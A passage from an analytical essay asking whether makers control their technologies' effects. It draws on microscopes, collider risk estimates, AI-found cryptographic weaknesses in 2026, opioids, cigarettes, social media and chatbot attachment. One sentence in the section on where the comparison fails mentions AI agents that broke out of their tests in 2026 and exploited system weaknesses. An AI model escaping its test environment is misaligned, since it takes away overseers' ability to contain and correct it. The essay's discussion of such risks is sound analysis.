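A defender of the claim might answer that these makers failed to keep their instruments to themselves. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, largely succeeded. He showed visitors his ordinary microscopes but kept the best ones, and his methods, to himself. He made about 500 tiny microscopes, each with a single lens, and the best surviving one magnifies more than 250 times. In 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society in London about creatures in water so small that its members doubted him. They included the first bacteria anyone had reported seeing.

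The secrecy did not stop others for long. Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, saw the creatures in November 1677 after several attempts. In 2021, researchers who scanned Leeuwenhoek's strongest surviving microscope with neutrons reported that its lens was a small glass ball. Hooke had described in print how to make such lenses.

Leeuwenhoek could keep his methods secret, but he wanted people to believe him, so he had to publish what he saw. Others learned from his letters what to look for. The largest effects came roughly two centuries later, after others had built better microscopes. In 1876 Robert Koch showed that a bacterium causes anthrax, and he and others soon found the microbes behind tuberculosis, cholera and other diseases. This knowledge helped doctors and engineers save a great many lives with sterile surgery, clean water and vaccines. It also made new weapons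 possible. During the First World War, German agents infected horses and mules with anthrax and glanders.

For his whole life, Leeuwenhoek had almost complete control over who had his best microscopes and how they used them, but this gave him no say in what microscopy led to. He never connected his "little animals" with disease or tried to direct medicine or war, so he isn't an example of a maker who aimed at one result and got another.

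### Colliders and the chance of a flawed argument

Most instruments affect the world only through what people learn from them. Particle colliders are a partial exception, because some people feared that the machine itself would do damage. A collider accelerates particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. Critics worried that the collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a lump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched. They also worried that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

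The collider's makers could not release it and correct it afterwards, so they had to argue in advance that its effects were limited. They relied mainly on an analogy with cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach, and have not destroyed them.

This analogy has the kind of gap that Bartha's test is meant to find. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates moves fast and might pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be slow enough to stay on Earth. A 1999 analysis therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. If these collisions produced dangerous lumps of strange matter, magnetic fields would slow the lumps and new stars would absorb them and then explode. Astronomers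 know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how many such lumps there can be. The analysis put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), on Long Island in New York, below 2 in a billion per year.

The trouble with such a figure is that the argument behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report estimates the chance of X if A is true, and the chance that matters is

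P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand.

1. The first term is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, which is still about one in a billion.
2. The second term is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
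3. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the report's own figure smaller barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva below 10⁻⁴⁰. If that figure replaced one in a billion in the example, the total risk would still be one in a million.

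A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The strange-matter analysis took about 30 steps, so a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts have also made large mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected it to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

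In 2005, five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case for it. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed, any observers would be living on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

That correction affects the weakest number in the example, the one in a thousand chance of disaster if the argument fails. A flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and here the repaired argument gave a lower limit than the original. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate, but reply that a very low value needs its own argument. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. With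 a one in ten thousand chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%.

The paper also applies the method to itself. If there is a 90% chance that its argument is wrong and people should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula does not forbid every experiment. Dropping a pencil could in theory cause a disaster, but so could not dropping it, and nobody knows how either would. When a worry is real, the remedy is to add independent arguments that the experiment is safe. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 study of black holes at the LHC by Steven Giddings and Mangano for doing this. Giddings and Mangano first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. They then argued that any that did not evaporate would probably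 keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left some trapped in the Earth. Finally, they calculated that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If the three arguments each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a billion. But they are not fully independent, because they share some physics. If the chance of an error that undermined all three were one in ten thousand, the chance that all three failed would be about one in ten thousand.

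The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009 without harm. Its makers were right about the outcome, but this record is little evidence of how large a risk they took, since seventeen years without harm would be almost certain whether the annual risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

Colliders support the view that makers can control a technology's effects, because their builders worked out the limits of the machine's physical effects in advance and stayed within them. Those limits did not cover the ideas that came out of the laboratory. The World Wide Web began as a system to help physicists share documents, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed in 1989 while working at CERN, the organisation that later built the Large Hadron Collider.

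### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI has become an instrument of discovery in mathematics, including the mathematics behind encryption, which depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to undo without a key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how one of the company's models found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result threatened any system in use, so the company published both.

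Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more dangerous findings in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", much as Jupiter had moons before Galileo looked. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American government's new standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

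The two companies control the instrument, since nobody else has these models. They also have considerable control over its use, and are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Galileo could not build such limits into a lens, for example to make a telescope that showed ships but not moons.

The two companies have less control over the findings. They have restricted access to them and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, but they concede that "American labs are not the only research labs". The companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too.

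People disagree about whether such research should slow down. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. One fear was that China might steal the results. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, pushed back against reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so what the government asked for is still in dispute.

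On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing down research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls AI "a powerful new instrument" that can help design stronger codes as well as attack existing ones. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, so that people can repair systems before attackers learn how to break them, but treats slower research as a different matter because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites this argument with approval. All three parties stand to gain from continued work, since Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and the other two sell AI.

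The history of cryptography gives the argument some support. Between 1970 and 1973, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out how two people can communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and they kept it secret. American academics published the same ideas a few years later, in 1976 and 1977. IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, by 1974 and stayed quiet about it at the NSA's request. Outsiders published it about sixteen years later, in 1990. IBM benefited from the delay because it had already designed its own cipher to resist the attack. However, both discoveries eventually became public, so we can't infer from them how many others have stayed secret.

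Whether early discovery helps depends on what defenders do with the warning. Suppose replacing the vulnerable encryption takes three years and a hostile state would find the weakness on its own in four. If the companies find it now and everyone starts work at once, the replacement is ready a year before the state could attack. If nobody finds it first, defenders start in year four at the earliest and remain exposed for three years. Even if spies steal the discovery after one year, the exposure lasts two years instead of three. But if most organisations ignore the warning, the discovery mainly gives spies something to steal. And if no hostile state would ever have found the weakness, discovering it creates a new risk.

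On these figures, research is the better choice if the warning leads to action. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, though they had expected this to take several years. They cannot make every bank and hospital do the same. New encryption also does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later.

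Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that "a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break", because a method that is faster in theory may still be far too slow to use. Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that cryptographers design their field expecting its methods to become obsolete. This preparation gives society more control over a discovery's effects than any attempt to keep it secret forever.

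### Where the comparison fails

The telescope and the microscope are counterexamples to the claim that creating a powerful technology always brings control over its effects. They also give some reason to expect that AI companies will be unable to control the consequences of their models' discoveries, because in both cases others can find the same facts, and people who learn them make their own decisions. The cryptography findings fit this pattern closely, as would a new way to make a drug or a poison.

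The comparison is much weaker for AI agents, because instruments are passive. When a telescope shows an enemy fleet, someone still has to interpret the sighting, believe it and act on it, and a law, an argument or a change of mind can affect the outcome at each step. An agent that discovers a weakness in a computer system can exploit it within seconds, as the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 did, and its maker may learn of the discovery only from the damage. The history of telescopes does not show how often that will happen or how well a maker could prevent it. The cane toads and Knight Capital's trading program are closer comparisons.

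AI's ability to act does not make it harder to control in every respect. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but Lipperhey could do neither with a telescope he had sold. A critic who infers from the telescope that AI companies will have no control overlooks this difference, but a defender cannot rely on it for models that anyone can download.

Much of what AI does also has little to do with discovery. When a model writes software for a business or keeps a lonely person company, its effects don't depend on a new fact that others can check. Telescopes and microscopes affected what people believed and did by changing what they knew, but they rarely made people crave using them.

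## The comparison with heroin, cigarettes and other addictive substances

Heroin adds very little to what its users can do, but it can change what they want. Comparing a new technology with heroin therefore raises two worries. The technology may have large effects that its maker did not choose, as the telescope did. It may also weaken the judgment of the people who would have to control it, a risk that telescopes don't pose.

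### Graham on concentrated products

In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010), the programmer and investor Paul Graham points out that hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all concentrated forms of something less addictive. He defines technological progress as making things do more of what people want. People call the result good if they are happy to want it, as with better solar cells, and bad if they wish they did not, as when chemists turned opium into heroin. Graham thinks "it's the same process at work" in both cases, and that it also cures diseases. Since progress is speeding up, he expects more and more products to become addictive, including some that people already use.

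Graham adds that societies develop customs that protect them, but the customs against cigarettes took about 100 years to develop. He doubts that governments could stop only the bad kind of progress, because restrictions would also slow the good kind and bans often do more harm than good.

Scott Berkun, in a reply also called *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, objects that technology is only "a kind of power". A hammer can build a house or kill a neighbour, so whether it counts as progress depends on how people use it. This is true of hammers, but Graham's examples are products that, unlike hammers, affect people's decision to use them again.

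His claim about acceleration is weaker because he offers no measurements to support it. The same progress also produced methadone, nicotine patches and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Whether the world becomes more addictive depends on how well remedies and customs keep up.

### Heroin, OxyContin and fentanyl

In 1874 C. R. Alder Wright, a chemist at St Mary's Hospital in London, boiled morphine with acetic anhydride and got a new compound, diacetylmorphine. He published the recipe but did not pursue the compound as a medicine. Felix Hoffmann made it again at the German company Bayer in August 1897, and in 1898 Bayer began selling it as Heroin, mainly for coughs. Tuberculosis and pneumonia were among the leading causes of death, so a drug that let patients breathe and sleep was in great demand. By 1899 Bayer was making about a ton a year and exporting it to more than 20 countries.

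Bayer had reason to be careful, because doctors already knew that morphine was addictive. Within a few years they were reporting that some patients needed growing doses of heroin. Bayer stopped making it in 1913, the United States restricted it under the Harrison Act of 1914, and Congress banned its manufacture in 1924. By then Bayer's decisions no longer mattered much, because anyone with morphine and a common industrial chemical could follow Wright's recipe, and smugglers supplied people who could not get heroin from doctors.

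OxyContin is a more complicated case because its maker misled people about the danger. Purdue Pharma launched it in 1996 as a pill that released oxycodone, a strong opioid, over about 12 hours. The American government approved a label saying that slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. Users found they could get the whole dose at once by crushing the pill. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to marketing the drug, with intent to mislead, as less addictive than other painkillers. Purdue itself pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020.

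In August 2010, Purdue introduced a version of OxyContin that was hard to crush. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users switched to heroin, which was more dangerous. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018 that heroin deaths then rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. The same pill might have prevented much of the harm if Purdue had sold it from the start in 1996, but by 2010 many users were already dependent.

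The Belgian chemist Paul Janssen developed fentanyl around 1960, and hospitals still use it as an anaesthetic and painkiller. It is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so a smuggler can carry the same number of doses in a fiftieth of the weight. Illegally made fentanyl spread through the United States from about 2013. Dasgupta (2026) writes in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* that a Chinese ban on production in 2018 created an opening for producers in Mexico. Janssen, who died in 2003, had no influence over any of this.

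Dasgupta puts American deaths from all drug overdoses at 66,937 in the year to April 2026, down 40.5% from a peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023. The CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), a release from the American public health agency, attributes 44,564 of the estimated 69,973 deaths in 2025 at least partly to opioids. The overall overdose death rate is still many times what it was in 1979, though a change in how officials classify deaths explains some of the rise.

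The recent fall in U.S. overdose deaths doesn't show that anyone has gained control of the problem. The CDC credits wider access to naloxone, more treatment and changes in the illegal supply, but Jennings (2026) notes in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that the agency has not determined how much each contributed. Deaths rose in 430 of the 1,624 counties where Jennings could measure the change.

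Part of the supply is also getting stronger again. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports fentanyl concentrations in the urine of people in treatment for drug problems. In the western states, the concentration fell by 59.3% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4% in two years, to about 50% above its early 2023 level. In the same region, traffickers were replacing counterfeit pills with powder, which is generally stronger, and health officials could only respond to the change.

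### What cigarette companies could control

Cigarette companies had far more control over their product than Bayer had over heroin, and they used much of it to keep people smoking. They could set how much nicotine a cigarette delivered by blending tobaccos, adding ammonia compounds and changing the paper and filter. Brown & Williamson bred a tobacco, Y-1, with about twice the usual nicotine and used it in several American brands. In 1963 the company's top lawyer wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that selling it was the company's business. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

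"Light" cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that let in air, so the machines that tested them recorded little tar and nicotine. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or inhaled more deeply, and got much more of both than the machines had recorded. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction.

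A maker that does not prevent harm may have been unable or unwilling to. One way to tell which is to ask what would have happened if it had tried. Cigarette companies could certainly have reduced nicotine, since Philip Morris removed nearly all of it from a brand called Next in 1989, but Next sold badly. A company that removed nicotine from all its brands would probably have lost most of its customers to competitors, so each company controlled its own cigarettes but not how much nicotine the public consumed.

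Cigarette companies had less control over cancer. Burning tobacco produces dozens of chemicals that cause it, and years of company research did not produce a cigarette that was both safe and popular. But the companies could have told people that smoking could cause cancer, which might have led many to quit. Instead, they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers in 1954 denying that anyone had proved the danger. They then paid for research that kept the question open, as the makers of leaded petrol had done.

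Cigarettes are a poor example of makers being helpless, because a cigarette maker can have good control over one effect, such as the nicotine dose, and use it against customers' interests.

Other people eventually reduced smoking, with taxes, advertising bans, warnings, smoke-free laws and help for people trying to quit. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the surgeon general's report on smoking and health. That share had halved by about 2004 and was about 11% in 2023. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, while smoking had caused 17.7 million. Worldwide, about one adult in three used tobacco in 2000 and about one in five does now, but tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year.

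These figures support Graham's view that protection against an addictive product comes slowly, but it has sometimes come faster. The share of American high-school students who used e-cigarettes reached 27.5% in 2019, after the brand Juul became popular, and fell to 7.8% by 2024. Parents, schools and regulators did not have to discover the danger because they already knew about nicotine.

### When a product changes what its users want

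In a 2022 government survey, about 68% of American smokers said they wanted to quit and 53% had tried in the past year, but fewer than 9% had recently succeeded.

Part of the reason is that people discount the future unevenly. Suppose someone values a cigarette at 4 and feeling healthier the next day at 10, and divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. If the cigarette is available now, it is worth 4 and the healthier day is worth 10 ÷ 2, or 5, so the person refuses. If withdrawal raises the value of the cigarette to 6, the person smokes it. But a week beforehand, the same cigarette is worth 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the healthier day is worth 10 ÷ 9, or 1.11. A smoker can therefore sincerely plan to quit next week and still smoke when the week arrives.

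Addiction affects makers as well as users. Edison learned from poor sales that he was wrong about the demand for dictation machines. But sales of an addictive product can rise because customers are finding it harder to stop. A company that uses sales to judge whether it is serving its customers will then get the wrong answer, even if its managers mean well. Governments can become financially dependent on addictive products too. China's government owns the world's largest cigarette company and relies on it for a substantial share of government revenue.

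Still, addiction seldom removes self-control entirely. The United States has had more former smokers than current ones for over twenty years. In the early 1970s the sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 5% became addicted again within a year of coming home. Heroin had been cheap and easy to get in Vietnam, but at home most of them had jobs, families and no regular supplier. Drugs also leave most of the public unaffected. A government can regulate heroin competently because few of its officials use it, but it is less able to regulate something nearly everyone uses, such as a phone.

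### Social media in court

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta (Instagram) and Google (YouTube) negligent. It was the first American trial over social media addiction to reach a verdict. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jurors blamed the companies for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The Daily Journal adds that the jurors split 10–2 on negligence and found that both companies had acted with malice. Meta has appealed.

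In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by state attorneys general. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists changes the company agreed to make for children, including a hard cap on daily use, no notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts. Meta can make such changes for all its users at once, which Bayer could not have done for everyone who took heroin. In this respect a social media company resembles a cigarette company, except that it can also redesign the product after people have started using it.

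The court cases are limited evidence about how often social media causes addiction. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, explains that judges chose test cases to represent thousands of similar claims, but the companies have settled most of the test cases before a verdict. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that the test cases were meant to be a statistical sample and that settlements spoil it. A settlement is also not an admission of liability. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska thinks the companies have decent defences, because it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win because they want to avoid a huge award.

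In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured self-control more directly. They paid some of about 2,000 American smartphone users to spend less time on social media and gave some an app that let them limit their own future use. People who had been paid to cut back still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Those who could set limits spent about 16% less time on the targeted apps, which were mostly social media, though nobody required them to set any. The economists estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which implies that most use is what people would choose on reflection.

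### Dependence on chatbots

AI chatbots could weaken self-command in a more personal way, because they can offer friendship. The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) added an adjustable pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal workings of an open-weight model. Turning it up made the model warmer, more personal and more likely to seek a relationship, and turning it down made the model colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

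At first, users found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was down to 4 points. But users of these models were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign that "wanting" had separated from "liking", a pattern psychologists also find in drug addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

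These effects are modest. Sadness at the end of conversations also grew with the colder models, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. Such sadness is different from being unable to stop. Because the researchers arranged the daily conversations, the trial could not show whether people would have kept using the models against their own wishes.

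Other trials found smaller effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end, with a regression coefficient of 0.10. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonely or dependent people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the trial jointly.

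In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, for three weeks, while a control group played word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social lives. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group of users scored about 18% higher over time on a measure of withdrawal, and another scored about 18% higher on a measure of failing to cut down. Neither group showed both increases, so chance may explain at least one of them.

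Severe cases probably exist but are uncommon. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes between people absorbed in role-play, in companionship, and in endless questions and answers. It draws on forum posts because cases are relatively rare, and people who post about a problem don't represent users in general. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else, which suggests that loneliness sometimes comes before dependence. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had then.

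Makers have considerable control over how attached users become. Kirk and colleagues could adjust a model's warmth much as a cigarette company adjusts nicotine, and attachment was strongest at moderate settings. They also found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Developers may not have intended this. They often train models on people's immediate ratings, and the trial shows that first impressions overstate how much people will enjoy a warm model after a month.

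Attachment can also make a mistake harder to correct. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested as if they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Many researchers object to calling heavy media use an addiction. Using Instagram does not cause fatal overdoses, and quitting does not cause the vomiting and cramps of heroin withdrawal. The main American manual of mental disorders lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The World Health Organization's classification lists both gambling disorder and gaming disorder, and neither lists chatbot addiction.

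Loose tests for addiction can make almost any enthusiasm look like one. In 2013, French researchers surveyed 1,129 tango dancers and found that about 45% were dependent on tango by criteria borrowed from drug dependence, compared with 7% under a stricter definition. The dancers reported far more good effects than bad ones.

The word "addiction" can also do harm. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2025 that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. When users were prompted to think of their habits as an addiction, they felt less in control. This is a good objection, even though the companies have an interest in making it, and it means that comparisons with heroin greatly exaggerate what a typical user of social media or a chatbot experiences.

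The objection matters less for the question of control, because a product can make people use it more than they would choose to without causing a medical disorder. The finding that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use doesn't depend on whether that use is called an addiction.

### Drugs and instruments side by side

The table applies the five conditions for control to the makers of instruments and drugs.

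| | Telescopes and microscopes | Heroin and other opioids | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker foresees the effects | No, since nobody knew what there was to see | Partly, since morphine was a warning | Not at first, but companies knew of the main harms by the 1960s |
| Maker keeps hold of it | Seldom, though Leeuwenhoek kept his best microscopes | No, because others can make it cheaply | Mostly, since a few companies designed most brands |
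| Rivals show restraint | No | Licensed firms do, under the law, but traffickers do not | Only where laws bind every company |
| People can change course later | Hardly, because they cannot unlearn a discovery | Slowly, and sometimes with new harm | Yes, but it took decades |
| It does not act by itself | True | True | True |

The last row of the table is the same in every column. Telescopes, cigarettes and heroin have no aims, yet Galileo could not choose what followed from his discoveries, and Bayer could not choose what became of heroin. The two comparisons refute the argument that people necessarily control a technology's effects because the technology has no will of its own. They also show that control can fail in different ways, because an instrument changes what people know while a drug changes what they want. A defence against one kind of failure may not work against the other, since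 publishing the facts about a drug, for example, doesn't cure a craving for it.

Examples such as telescopes and heroin don't show how often makers lose control, because nobody picked them at random. Someone arguing that makers keep control could cite aspirin. Bayer's laboratory made it in August 1897, less than two weeks before it made heroin, by adding the same chemical group to another known drug. The company can look in control of its inventions or reckless, depending on which of the two drugs someone cites. Even aspirin is weak evidence of control, because doctors now use it to prevent heart attacks, whereas Bayer's head of pharmacology had worried that it would damage the heart.

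Suppose one person believes that 5% of powerful technologies escape their makers' control and another believes that 50% do. If someone picks two at random and both turn out to have escaped, this is strong evidence for the higher figure, because it would happen 25% of the time if the rate were 50% and only 0.25% of the time if it were 5%. But if a writer searches through a hundred technologies for two that escaped, the search will almost certainly succeed whichever figure is right, so finding them gives neither person much reason to change their mind.
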